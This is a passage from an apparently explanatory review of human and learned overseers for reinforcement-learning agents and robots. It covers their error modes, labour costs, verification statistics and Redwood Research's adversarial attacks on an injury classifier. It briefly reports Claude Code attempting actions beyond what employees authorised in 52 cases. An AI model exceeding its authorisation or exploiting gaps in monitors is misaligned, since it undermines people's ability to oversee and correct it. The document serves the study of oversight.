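*μ* is the mean of the five agents' estimates of future reward, *σ* is their standard deviation, and *α* and *β* are weights the researchers choose. With a negative *α* and a positive *β*, the score *U* rises when the estimates are low or differ widely from each other. The software would call a human whenever *U* exceeded a threshold.

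The table shows how this works with invented estimates, using *α* = −1, *β* = 1 and a threshold of −4.

| Situation | The five estimates | *μ* | *σ* | *U* | Human called? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | 6, 7, 7, 6, 7 | 6.6 | 0.5 | −6.1 | No |
| Unfamiliar | 1, 8, 2, 9, 5 | 5.0 | 3.2 | −1.8 | Yes |
| Dangerous, but all five agents overlook it | 7, 7, 6, 7, 7 | 6.8 | 0.4 | −6.4 | No |

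The case in the last row undermines a guarantee. Five agents trained on the same levels can share a blind spot, in which case they will agree and all be wrong. The score in that row is lower than in the safe one, so any threshold low enough to call the human in the dangerous situation would also call the human in the safe one.

Kenton and colleagues ran the agents on 1,000 new levels and checked how well the score *U* predicted a catastrophe within the next step or the next ten. For each threshold, they plotted the share of catastrophes it would catch against its share of false alarms. For agents trained on 10 levels, adding the disagreement term to the mean clearly improved predictions for the next step. Predictions for the next ten steps were worse overall, and disagreement helped less. It also helped less when the agents had trained on 200 levels, perhaps because agents with more experience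 agree more often, including on their remaining mistakes.

This pattern makes it harder to use the score to prevent accidents. If a jump into lava takes five steps, a warning one step ahead comes when the agent is already in the air. A warning ten steps ahead would leave time to act, but it is much less reliable. Lipton and colleagues had the same problem with their danger predictor.

A person also needs time to react. For environments where actions can be delayed, Saunders and colleagues suggest that when the software flags an action as possibly leading to a new situation, it should block the action and send it to a human to judge later. This might suit an agent that sends emails, but it would not help one that is halfway through a jump, and it still depends on the software flagging the action. Unlike the rules for asking in theorems about agents that seek help, disagreement has not been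 proven to appear before every danger.

The agent can also respond to uncertainty by itself. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes an agent that learns in several training environments to predict the effects of its actions and to estimate how uncertain those predictions are. In a new environment, it picks the action with the best worst-case forecast. In a driving task with vehicles of different sizes, this was substantially safer than adapting without such caution. However, the agent considers only the outcomes its own model forecasts, so a danger missing from the model would not make it cautious.

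### Robots that learn when to intervene

Robotics researchers have recently begun to automate the human supervisor's job on real machines, though a human can still take over in the systems they compare. One of the newest, *UniIntervene++* (October 2026), trained a robot arm on five tasks: transferring a ring, inserting a tube, inserting a USB plug, wiping a whiteboard and folding a towel.

At each decision point, a learned scheduler gives control of the arm to one of three controllers. One is the policy in training, another steers the arm back towards a path from a successful demonstration, and the third runs a scripted plan of simple movements and gripper commands. The scheduler learns from the reward for completing the task, minus a penalty for using assistance. It sometimes has to let the policy act without help for a while so that the system can measure how well the policy does alone.

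The paper compares this system with three others. In HIL-SERL, a human operator supplies the corrections. AutoSERL recovers from mistakes using a single demonstration. UniIntervene, this system's predecessor, detects when a task is going badly and calls a recovery policy learned in advance.

| System | Final test episodes that failed | Training steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 16.3% | 54.0% |
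| AutoSERL | 26.3% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene | 16.3% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | 10.3% | 0.77% |

The percentages are averages over the five tasks, with 60 test episodes per task. UniIntervene++ failed to finish the task in 31 of 300 episodes, for example because a ring never reached its place. Most of these failures were presumably harmless, but the paper does not report how many dangerous events occurred.

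The drop in human control saved a lot of labour. In the ring task, which had the longest training run, the human controlled 0.30% of 82,000 steps, or about 250 steps, which is roughly 24 seconds in 131 minutes. But human takeovers happened mainly early in training, when the immature policy could get into unsafe states and needed someone to override it. Automated controllers handled routine corrections, and much of the human's remaining work was keeping the robot safe. A run without the human would show whether the robot needed that protection, but the paper doesn't report one.

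The scheduler also differs from the learned overseer in the Atari games. It learns which controller is most likely to complete the task, rather than training on a human's judgements about which actions are unacceptable, and its reward has no separate term for danger. Choosing the controller most likely to succeed often avoids danger too, but a risky shortcut that usually works could receive a high value.

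In the older systems, the automated supervisor stays fixed while the policy changes. UniIntervene learned its recovery behaviour beforehand and did not update it during training on the task. According to the UniIntervene++ paper, the remaining need for human control suggests that this fixed behaviour did not cover all the failures the changing policy ran into. In one AutoSERL episode, the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL guided the arm back to the demonstrated path, and the arm continued through the rest of the movement with nothing in its grip, because the recovery routine could correct the arm's position but not a missed grasp.

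UniIntervene++ reduces this problem by continuing to learn, but it needs new failures to learn from. That is acceptable when a failed grasp wastes a few seconds. If an outcome is unacceptable even once, the human has to catch the first instance.

### Searching for failures before the agent finds them

Researchers can also have people or programs attack an overseer to find its gaps before an agent exploits them. In security work, this is called red-teaming.

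Saunders and colleagues proposed a similar extension to their scheme. During the supervised phase, the agent would explore systematically and aggressively, attempting many catastrophes early on while the human was there to block them. Researchers could also train an agent in a simulator to seek out catastrophes, then let the human oversee it. Either way, the overseer would learn from far more examples of dangerous actions than an agent in ordinary early training would produce.

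The Pong experiment did part of this with an agent that sought catastrophes, but used it only to test an overseer that had already finished training. Under the proposal, the agent's attempts would also become training data. Such an agent would still find only the catastrophes it was able to cause, so a danger that requires skilled play could remain hidden until a better agent was used.

One reason to search for failures is that training normally minimises average error, which barely changes if the classifier fails on a few very rare inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an essay on training methods for advanced AI, makes this point about systems that learn acceptable behaviour as part of their overall performance. Such training gives assurance only on average, and only if the situations in use follow the same distribution as those in training.

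In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (2019), Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied the same problem for agents without an overseer. They examined the environment settings in which an agent did worst, to see whether it failed to generalise despite a high average score. Finding such settings is useful for testing, but to improve an overseer, researchers also have to train it on what they find and then check whether new attacks have become harder.

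### Attacking a filter for injuries

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, carried out this whole cycle on a text classifier in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model read three sentences from a story and wrote a fourth. A sentence that introduced an injury to any character counted as a catastrophe, and the classifier, trained on people's judgements, had to block it.

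The set-up has the same rationale as the Atari scheme. Ziegler and colleagues assume that people can recognise a catastrophe when they look closely, but cannot look at everything. A company might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not the hundreds of millions produced once the system is in use.

The story task was easier than a game because the story-writing model did not learn from the classifier's decisions. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, Ziegler explains that the team left this model unchanged and kept drawing sentences until the classifier accepted one. The model therefore could not learn to write sentences that the classifier wrongly accepted. Human attackers looked for such sentences instead.

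False alarms did little harm, because the model could always generate another sentence. This allowed Ziegler and colleagues to set the threshold at about 0.002, where the classifier blocked around a quarter of harmless examples. People who compared filtered with unfiltered sentences rated them almost equally good. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their reliability to the strict threshold and say that it may not carry over to other tasks.

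The first version of the classifier learned from 166,210 labelled examples based on fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three rounds:

1. Contractors wrote injuries that the classifier failed to recognise.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased the successful attacks to produce more of them.
3. Contractors rewrote examples with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

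After each round, people labelled the new examples. The researchers added these to the training data, removed an equal number of ordinary examples, and trained a new classifier. The amount of data stayed the same, so any improvement came from the kind of data.

The attacks made no visible difference on ordinary examples. The test set held 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original and final classifiers each missed two of these injuries, and an intermediate version missed three. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so even a test of this size can't show which classifier is safer. The test was also expensive, since at least two people had to label every example.

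The classifiers differ much more clearly in how long contractors needed to find a failure. The table gives the average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Contractor without the tool | Contractor with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before any adversarial training | 20 (16–24) | 13 (12–14) |
| After all three rounds | 44 (31–67) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the effort needed to find a failure, and the improvement is unlikely to be luck because the intervals do not overlap. For a guarantee, the absolute times matter more than the improvement. The original classifier caught 99.9% of the injuries in the ordinary test, but a contractor without special tools needed 20 minutes to find one that it missed. The 99.9% and 20-minute figures may not describe exactly the same filter, because an attack during the training rounds counted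 as soon as the score fell below 0.05, a looser limit than the final 0.002. At 26 minutes per success, someone attacking the final classifier for a 40-hour week would find about ninety failures.

The time attackers need to find a failure depends on their skill and tools as well as on the classifier, and the tool alone cut it by more than a third. Doubling that time therefore doesn't mean there are half as many failures. An agent in training can keep searching for millions of steps. If it is rewarded for actions the overseer should block, an extra 13 minutes of human effort per attack may offer little protection.

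The remaining failures did seem milder. One researcher rated ten successful attacks on each classifier without knowing which classifier they came from. The worst attack on the original classifier referred fairly openly to a character who had lost a hand, while the worst on the final version only implied that a character's father had died. Forty ratings by one person are weak evidence. More seriously, when the researchers attacked their own classifiers using different tactics, they found failures that involved direct injury. The mildness of the contractors' examples therefore reflects how the contractors worked as well as the classifier.

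The same doubt applies to the doubled attack time. Ziegler and colleagues claim more robustness only against attacks similar to those in training. A classifier might become harder to fool because it has learned to recognise the contractors' style, without getting better at recognising injuries in general. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because the final test used the same kind of attack as the last training round. Attacks that succeeded against the final classifier also worked nearly as well against its predecessors, so three rounds of training had failed to fix most of these weaknesses.

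Redwood Research later called the original tone of its project summary "overly positive considering our somewhat weak results", in an update that appears in BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training*.

The classifier had 304 million parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, and Ziegler and colleagues expected larger models to do substantially better but still fail sometimes. The exact attack times are therefore weak evidence of what a current model could do. Adversarial training pushes a classifier to avoid catastrophic failures if the attacks cover the space of catastrophic inputs well enough, but a team that has stopped finding failures cannot tell whether it has covered that space or run out of ideas. Ziegler and colleagues therefore recommend statistical methods for estimating the rate of very rare failures, and mathematical methods for putting an upper limit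 on how often a classifier can fail.

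## How the human trainer limits the overseer

The classifier in the lava experiments learned from a simulator's accurate labels and still missed some dangers. An overseer that learns from a person also learns that person's mistakes, though random mistakes do much less damage than systematic ones.

### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a warehouse robot is about to drive into someone on 100 occasions. Its human trainer blocks it 90 times and misses the other 10 because they blinked or glanced away. The missed cases look just like the rest, so the overseer cannot learn to treat them differently. Saunders and colleagues trained their overseer with cross-entropy, a standard measure of error. A classifier trained this way tends to give cases it can't tell apart a score equal to the share that the human blocked, so all 100 cases here would score about 0.9. With a threshold of 0.5, the overseer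 would block all of them and be more reliable than its trainer.

Now suppose the ten misses all involve people kneeling on the floor, whom the trainer mistakes for boxes. The overseer can distinguish kneeling people from standing people, so it learns a score near 1 for those standing and near 0 for those kneeling. It therefore lets the robot drive into anyone who is kneeling.

Averaging works only if similar cases come up many times. Pronovost and colleagues tested an extreme case in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, where a program acted as the supervisor and randomly failed to stop some bad actions. If it misses with probability *p*, the average penalty for a bad action falls from 1 to 1 − *p*, but the same actions are still penalized. Their method, RIFT, adjusts an existing policy to avoid interventions. The adjusted policy landed successfully in 99% of attempts when the supervisor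 missed 90% of bad actions, and in 95% when it missed 99%. But training ran for 2.5 million steps, whereas the Pong labels included only 120 catastrophes.

Some methods assume that the human's judgement is correct. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained two robots in 15 minutes each by assuming that the human's actions are optimal and that any robot action the human does not correct is acceptable. These assumptions speed up learning, but a robot trained this way will also learn any mistake its trainer makes consistently.

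### How few wrong labels it takes

In Pong, the trainer saw about 166 observations for every catastrophic one, so finding 120 catastrophes meant labeling about 20,000 observations. If the trainer mislabeled 0.1% of them, about 20 labels would be wrong, or one for every six true catastrophes. The harm from these errors would depend on which observations were mislabeled.

| Where the 20 errors fall | Result |
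|---|---|
| Evenly across all observations | About 20 safe actions carry a "catastrophic" label, and probably no catastrophe carries a "safe" one |
| Only on catastrophes | 20 of the 120 catastrophes carry a "safe" label |

The trainer is 99.9% accurate in both rows. In the first row, about one in seven "catastrophic" labels is wrong, which mainly causes false alarms. In the second, the overseer learns from the data to allow a sixth of the catastrophes.

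A missed intervention usually does more harm than a needless one. During the supervised phase, nobody else is there to stop an action the trainer misses, so the catastrophe happens. The wrong label then makes the overseer more likely to allow similar actions, and if those actions earn a reward, the agent will learn to repeat them. A needless intervention reduces the agent's reward, and if there are many, the researchers will notice that the agent isn't learning.

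Testing on held-out examples may not reveal missed interventions, because the same trainer labelled them. If the trainer labelled a catastrophe as safe, the test marks the overseer correct for allowing it. An overseer can therefore get a perfect score by agreeing with its trainer and still allow catastrophes that the trainer missed.

Pronovost and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they measured how well an agent learns its task. RIFT's success rate fell to 61% when needless stops would interrupt 99% of otherwise good flights. Each stop ended the episode, so the agent learned nothing about what came next. Crashes in the simulator did no harm. Needless stops can also leave gaps in the labels, as blocking did in Space Invaders.

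In Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues gave the catastrophic examples as much total weight as the safe ones. At Pong's ratio of safe to catastrophic examples, one catastrophic label would count as much as about 166 safe labels. This weighting helps when the trainer occasionally misses a kind of catastrophe, because the correctly labelled examples of that kind easily outweigh the mislabelled ones, but it doesn't help when the trainer always misses that kind.

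### Late reactions

A trainer who reacts late labels the first steps of a mistake as safe. If a car drifts for ten steps before the trainer brakes, the overseer learns to allow the drift and to intervene only at the end, when braking may no longer help.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, measured how much delayed interventions hurt learning on a simulated humanoid robot. A program added up the robot's recent errors relative to an expert policy and handed control to the expert when the sum passed a threshold, so a higher threshold meant a later intervention. The researchers then trained the robot on datasets of equal size with HG-DAgger, a method that imitates the expert's corrections.

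| Delay in the training data | Reward | Terminations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Terminations tripled and reward fell by a fifth from low to high delay, though the paper gives no unit for terminations. Late corrections show a robot how to recover from a serious error but not how to avoid it.

Pronovost and colleagues delayed the interventions in Lunar Lander by a fixed number of steps. RLIF, an earlier method that learns only to avoid interventions, succeeded in 62% of attempts with no delay, 35% with a delay of 20 steps and 1% with a delay of 32. RIFT's success rate stayed at about 99%, presumably because it also kept close to a policy that already contained some information about landing. A classifier that learns only from blocking decisions lacks this second source of information.

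Programs played the supervisor in both experiments. Zhu and colleagues also had human experts supervise simulated cars, and on multiple occasions an expert did not react in time. Others saw a mistake developing but may have waited to see whether the car would recover. The researchers did not count these cases and had asked the experts to aim for particular levels of delay, so the sessions can't show how late people usually intervene.

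Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found more evidence that people wait. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, producing 24 runs and about 200,000 steps. The researchers used a separately trained expert policy to judge each action and to estimate *V\**(*s*), the future reward that the expert could expect from state *s*. The quality of the robot's current action barely differed between moments when people stepped in and moments when they did not. People tended to step in after progress had stalled over several steps, which the researchers model like this:

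P(intervention at time *t*) = *α* if *V\**(*s*ₜ) − *V\**(*s*ₜ₋ₖ) < *δ*, and *β* otherwise

Here *k* is the number of steps the person looks back, *δ* is the least progress they will tolerate, and *α* is the higher of the two probabilities.

If people judge by the last *k* steps, they may give the same frame and action different labels. An overseer that sees only one frame and the proposed action, like the one in the Atari games, can't tell which label applies. The finding also weakens the evidence from Lunar Lander, where the simulated supervisor usually judged only the current action. However, the participants were helping a stuck robot, and people may react faster to an obvious danger.

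### Lapses of attention

Catastrophic attempts become rarer as the agent improves, so the trainer has less to do. Early in the Pong experiment, the trainer took about 0.8 seconds per observation and saw a catastrophic attempt about every two minutes. Once the agent had mastered the game, it made one attempt per 100,000 frames, which would have been one every 22 hours at the same viewing speed.

Coding agents show how people handle a long series of mostly routine decisions. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, normally asks the user for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts. The company says people stop paying close attention over time, which it calls approval fatigue.

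Most requests may deserve approval, so the 93% approval rate alone does not show carelessness. The table shows two hypothetical users who each see 1,000 requests, 5 of them dangerous.

| | Careful user | Careless user |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 65 of 995 | 70 of 995 |
| Share of all requests accepted | 93% | 93% |

To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know how many dangerous requests people approve. They could test this by planting known dangerous requests among ordinary ones, but Anthropic does not report such a test. It did collect 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to go beyond what an employee had authorised. In each case, either the employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, but Anthropic does not say how many cases fall into each group. The 52 cases also leave out dangerous actions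 that nobody noticed.

Other research gives only indirect evidence. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, cites earlier findings that people pay less attention to repeated warnings and monitor automation less closely when they are busy. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. They may have moved their attention from individual requests to the agent's overall progress. The study notes that little is known about whether developers who carefully review an agent's code look as closely at the actions it asks to take.

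*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to the problems described in 105 of 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by turning off all prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. The reports can't be used to estimate how often people approve dangerous requests, because they don't count the ones that people refused.

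An overseer trained on approvals that people gave automatically, without looking at the request, would learn that the approved actions were acceptable. Developers would need to record whether a person had looked at each request and leave automatic approvals out of the training data.

### Inconsistency within and between people

Even attentive people do not always step in at the same moment. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would intervene.

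More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames (a third of a second). The second operator was less consistent, with 39% of interventions differing by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 (over 3.3 seconds). If a trainer's timing varies by 100 frames, the same 100 frames can count as safe on one viewing and dangerous on another.

If the point at which the human steps in varies randomly, an overseer trained on many examples will learn scores that rise gradually as the failure approaches. A low threshold would then make it step in about as early as the trainer ever did, but it would also raise more false alarms. But if one operator always waits longer than the other, the result also depends on who labelled which situations.

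The study may not reflect live supervision very well, because every video ended in failure and nothing was at stake. Rewatching a video might make people more consistent than they would be live, or it might lead them to step in earlier each time because they know what is coming. Two operators are also too few to show how much people differ in general.

Zhang and colleagues make the agent more careful but don't make the labels more consistent. Their robot estimates a range of outcomes for each possible action and chooses the action whose worse outcomes are least bad. In a simulated box-arranging task, removing this caution led to an average of 28 more safety violations during training.

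### Dangers the trainer does not recognise

If a trainer does not recognise a danger, more examples of it will train the overseer more strongly to treat it as safe. Pronovost and colleagues created this kind of blind spot in Lunar Lander. Their simulated supervisor intervened whenever the lander entered conditions that an expert pilot never got into. Some versions of the supervisor used only horizontal criteria. RIFT learned to avoid interventions under these supervisors too, but when it failed, it crashed into the ground, which those criteria did not cover.

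A person can have the same blind spot when harm is delayed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but the script can contain any code, and the prompt doesn't show what it will do to the user's files. A user could read every prompt carefully and still approve a command that deletes something important.

When the harm finally appears, it may be hard to tell which earlier action caused it. One possible fix is to mark the steps before an intervention as bad. Zhu and colleagues tried this in their driving simulations with an older method, Expert Intervention Learning, using windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking the whole 30-step window as bad worked poorly, apparently because it also contained good actions. In the version they settled on, only steps outside the window counted as good. On a highway, every run with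 this version ended early because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side. With HG-DAgger, which ignores the timing of interventions, 85% of runs ended this way. On a roundabout, 30% of runs ended this way with the older method and 36% with HG-DAgger.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the highway result to the method's assumption that a state is good if no intervention follows. The assumption is wrong when the expert reacts late or never sees the danger. Theorems about agents that can ask a human mentor for help have a similar gap, because their guarantees are relative to what the mentor would do.

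### How well the remedies work

A classifier can help find its trainer's random mistakes, because a wrong label stands out from many similar cases with correct ones. Saunders and colleagues checked only the frames where the classifier disagreed with the label. At 0.8 seconds per label, checking 200 disagreements would take less than three minutes, compared with about 4.4 hours for all 20,000 labels. Deaths in Road Runner fell sharply after the researchers corrected labels, but they did not test how much this check contributed. The check also cannot find mistakes that the classifier has learned. The warehouse overseer would classify kneeling people as boxes, as its trainer did, so those labels would never come up for review.

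Using several labellers should also reduce random mistakes. If three people each independently miss 10% of catastrophes, a majority vote would miss 2.8%, and blocking whenever any of them objects would miss 0.1%. If each also wrongly objects to 1% of safe actions, blocking on any objection would block about 3% of safe actions. But if half of each person's misses involve a danger that none of the three recognises, no voting rule can reduce the miss rate below 5%. Labellers with different expertise might help more than additional people with the same training. Zhang and colleagues had two people mark the same videos, but did not test whether combining their marks produces better training data.

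Slowing the environment gives the trainer more time to react. At 30 frames per second, a one-second delay covers 30 frames, but at a tenth of the speed it covers only 3. The results from the humanoid robot suggest that shorter delays would help, although they come from a simulated supervisor. Saunders and colleagues did not compare labels from their slowed games with labels made at full speed. Slowing the game does not help if the trainer is deliberately waiting to see whether the agent recovers, and it lengthens the session, which may lead to more lapses. Real traffic can't be slowed down. In *Q&A with William Saunders*, Saunders notes that even the safety driver of a self-driving car can struggle to notice a problem and intervene in time.

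Saunders and colleagues also suggested asking trainers what exactly caused a catastrophe, so that the overseer could learn from fewer examples, but they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Zhu and colleagues, who asked their human experts to rate how late each intervention was, from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a crash that the expert could no longer prevent. They used these ratings to work out which earlier actions were probably to blame.

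On the highway, 34% of runs ended early with this method. The figure rose to 58% when the researchers replaced the experts' ratings with the level of delay the experts had been asked to aim for, which suggests that the ratings were useful. The improvement over HG-DAgger was smaller on the roundabout (24% against 36%) and at an intersection (40% against 45%). Part of the highway result came from extra drives without supervision, which are only an option in a simulator because they involve crashing cars. Every early ending in these drives automatically received a rating of 4. Without the extra drives, 50% of highway runs ended early.

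A rating of lateness is also less informative than a reason, because it helps show when a mistake happened but not what was dangerous about it. An explanation might show that a trainer is using the wrong rule, such as treating every low shape on the warehouse floor as a box, but someone else would have to notice the error.

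## How many supervised episodes a complex game would need

Even a trainer who never made a mistake would have limited time. Pong took about 20 supervised episodes, but Saunders and colleagues concluded that their scheme would not scale to more complex Atari games, because some would take years of human labour.

### The labour formula

Let *t* be the average number of seconds the trainer takes to judge one observation, meaning a state and the agent's proposed action. The overseer needs *N* examples of catastrophic actions, and these turn up only when the agent attempts them. If one observation in *ρ* is catastrophic, collecting *N* examples means judging about *ρ* × *N* observations. The total time *C* is therefore

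*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

In Pong, *t* was 0.8 seconds, *ρ* was 166 and *N* was 120. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. This matches the length of the supervised phase because all three numbers come from that session. The formula is useful for estimating how long supervision would take if one of them changed.

Saunders and colleagues imagined an agent that had already learned to avoid catastrophes in a similar game. It might still need an overseer, because nobody could be sure that its caution would carry over to Pong. An agent that has mastered Pong attempts a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, so they changed *ρ* to 100,000. Even for the simple rule of keeping a paddle away from the bottom of the screen, labelling would then take 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days around the clock or 333 eight-hour working days.

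The paper also gives the careful agent's rate as about one attempt per 100 episodes, which implies roughly 1,000 frames per episode. At that length, the fresh agent's 19,920 observations are about 20 episodes, and the careful agent's 12 million are about 12,000.

### Why a safer agent makes its overseer costlier to train

The two cases differ by a factor of 600, although the danger, classifier and trainer are the same. The overseer learns to recognise catastrophes from examples, but a careful agent rarely produces any, so the trainer spends almost all their time confirming that safe actions are safe.

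Examples also become rarer during the supervised phase, because the penalties train the agent to stop proposing catastrophic actions. In Pong, attempts became rare after about 200,000 frames. At the early rate, the trainer could have collected about 1,200 examples by then, in 44 hours, but the true number would be lower because attempts became less frequent along the way. After that, each example would take about 22 hours. Pong required only 120 examples, but if the danger had required ten times as many, the trainer would have had to collect some of them at this slower rate.

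Blocking actions without a penalty might keep the agent proposing them for longer. Saunders and colleagues do not report trying this.

### Dangers that the agent takes a long time to reach

A single value of *ρ* can hide a gap in the labels. In Space Invaders, labels for the middle and right barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours without varied starting positions, about 16 times as long as the actual session. Each kind of catastrophe *k* has its own ratio *ρₖ* and needs its own number of examples *Nₖ*. Since the trainer collects them all from the same stream of play, the slowest kind sets the total:

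*C* = *t* × max(*ρₖ* × *Nₖ*)

Montezuma's Revenge is a much harder case. The player explores a pyramid whose first level has 24 rooms, collecting keys to open doors and avoiding deadly traps. Saunders and colleagues suppose that walking off a ledge and dying counts as a catastrophe. An agent new to the game probably falls often, so the trainer could quickly collect examples from the first room. But they estimated that the algorithms of 2017 might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges. The trainer would have to keep watching until the agent had reached them all, even if the overseer needed very few examples from each room.

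At 0.8 seconds per frame, 100 million frames take about 2.5 years around the clock. Saunders and colleagues assume that a person needs at least 0.1 seconds per observation. At that speed, the job takes roughly 2,800 hours, which is 116 days around the clock or 16 months at 40 hours a week. They estimate "at least a year", which fits either the 40-hour week at that speed or about 0.3 seconds per frame around the clock.

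The estimate also depends on what counts as an observation. Atari agents usually repeat each action for four frames, so the trainer might only have to judge one frame in four. That would reduce the range to between 29 and 231 days. The Pong figures probably count actions already, because 1,000 frames last only 17 seconds at normal speed, too short for a full game.

### Training an overseer and verifying it

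These estimates cover only the labels needed to train an overseer. Measuring how often it fails takes a separate and usually much larger sample.

The rule of three shows how many clean episodes a given limit requires. If each episode fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

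(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers need about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

Verification can take longer than training, even in a simulator. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* describes a simulated humanoid that learned to stand in just under 300,000 episodes and then fell about once in 110,000. By the rule of three, random testing would need about 330,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of producing a fall. A test of 50,000 episodes would have had a 63% chance of showing none.

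A limit of 1 in 10,000 may also be too weak for an outcome that is unacceptable even once, because it allows an average of one failure over the next 10,000 episodes. Suppose instead that the expected number of failures over *N* future episodes must stay below 0.05, which keeps the chance of any failure below about 5%. By the rule of three, *N* × 3/*n* must then be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least 60*N*. An overseer meant for 10,000 episodes would first have to complete 600,000 without a failure.

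The table converts these numbers into human time at 1,000 frames per episode and 0.8 seconds per frame.

| Purpose | Episodes | Human time, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Train the overseer on a fresh Pong agent | 20 | 4.4 hours |
| Train it on a careful Pong agent | 12,000 | 110 days |
| Show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 episodes fail | 30,000 | 278 days |
| Keep expected failures over 10,000 future episodes to 0.05 | 600,000 | 15 years |

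In Pong, a program could do the checking by reading the paddle's position, and a miss would hurt nobody. With a real danger, a human would have to watch the test and be ready to block any dangerous action the overseer let through, which is the labour the scheme was meant to save.

A good overseer can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000 episodes, a tenth of the limit, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 episodes. After a failure, the researchers would probably retrain it, and the count would restart because retraining produces a different classifier.

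Testing the overseer on attempted catastrophes is quicker than testing it on whole episodes. The failure rate per episode equals the number of attempts per episode times the overseer's miss rate. The trained Pong agent made about 0.012 attempts per episode, so keeping failures below 1 in 10,000 episodes requires a miss rate below about 0.8%. To show this by the rule of three, the overseer would have to block about 360 attempts in a row. An agent that attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames would make that many attempts in about 60 episodes, or 13 hours of human time. But the test is valid only if these attempts resemble the trained agent's and the trained agent keeps making attempts at the same low rate. Neither condition would have held in Road Runner, where the agent found a new way to die and used it more and more often.

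These verification figures all assume no distribution shift, meaning that the agent, the overseer and the game stay the same. An agent that keeps learning breaks this assumption, no matter how many episodes it has already completed without a failure.

### Ways to reduce the labour

Faster labelling helps only a little. Cutting the time per observation from 0.8 seconds to the assumed minimum of 0.1 seconds would reduce the total labelling time only eightfold, and a hurried trainer would probably make more mistakes.

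Having the agent seek out catastrophes lowers *ρ* and could save much more time. If the Pong agent had attempted a catastrophe every ten frames, the trainer could have collected 120 examples in 16 minutes. But the overseer also needs plenty of safe examples, so *ρ* cannot usefully fall to 1.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* suggests a way to deal with the shortage of examples from careful agents. The researchers trained a network to predict which starting situations would lead to failure, using records from earlier versions of the agent, which failed more often. They then tested the final agent in the situations the network rated most dangerous. For the typical agent, this method needed 198 times fewer episodes than random testing to find a failure in a driving simulator, and 3,100 times fewer with the humanoid. In the scheme, this would mean collecting labels from clumsy agents and using them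 to choose where a careful agent starts.

The method works only if the final agent fails in ways related to the earlier failures. The researchers also tried repeating the starting situations that had caused failures during training. For one of the five humanoid agents, this found no failures, although the agent could still fall. A predictor trained on the Road Runner agent's earlier deaths might have missed the agent's late discovery of the top right corner. The method also requires researchers to choose the starting situation, which is easy in a simulator but may be dangerous or impossible elsewhere.

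Selective querying reduces the share of observations that the human has to judge. Saunders and colleagues suggest that in Montezuma's Revenge, the human could take a break while the agent is in familiar rooms and return when it is about to enter a new one. If the human watched only the first 100,000 frames the agent spent in each of the 24 rooms, they would judge 2.4 million frames. At 0.8 seconds each, that would take 22 days, compared with 2.5 years for all 100 million.

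The saving depends on recognising every situation that needs a human. The room number alone would not be enough, because some rooms are dark unless the player carries a torch, and a ledge may be invisible without one. Some theorems bound how often an agent has to ask for help, but only under assumptions about its environment and the human.

A more data-efficient classifier needs fewer examples, which lowers *N*. With 12 examples instead of 120, labelling would take 27 minutes for the fresh Pong agent and 11 days for the careful one. The Montezuma's Revenge estimate would not change, because most of that time is spent waiting for the agent to reach new rooms. It would fall only if the classifier could learn about ledges in a few rooms and recognise them reliably in the rest. Showing this would still require a verification sample.

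### What newer agents change

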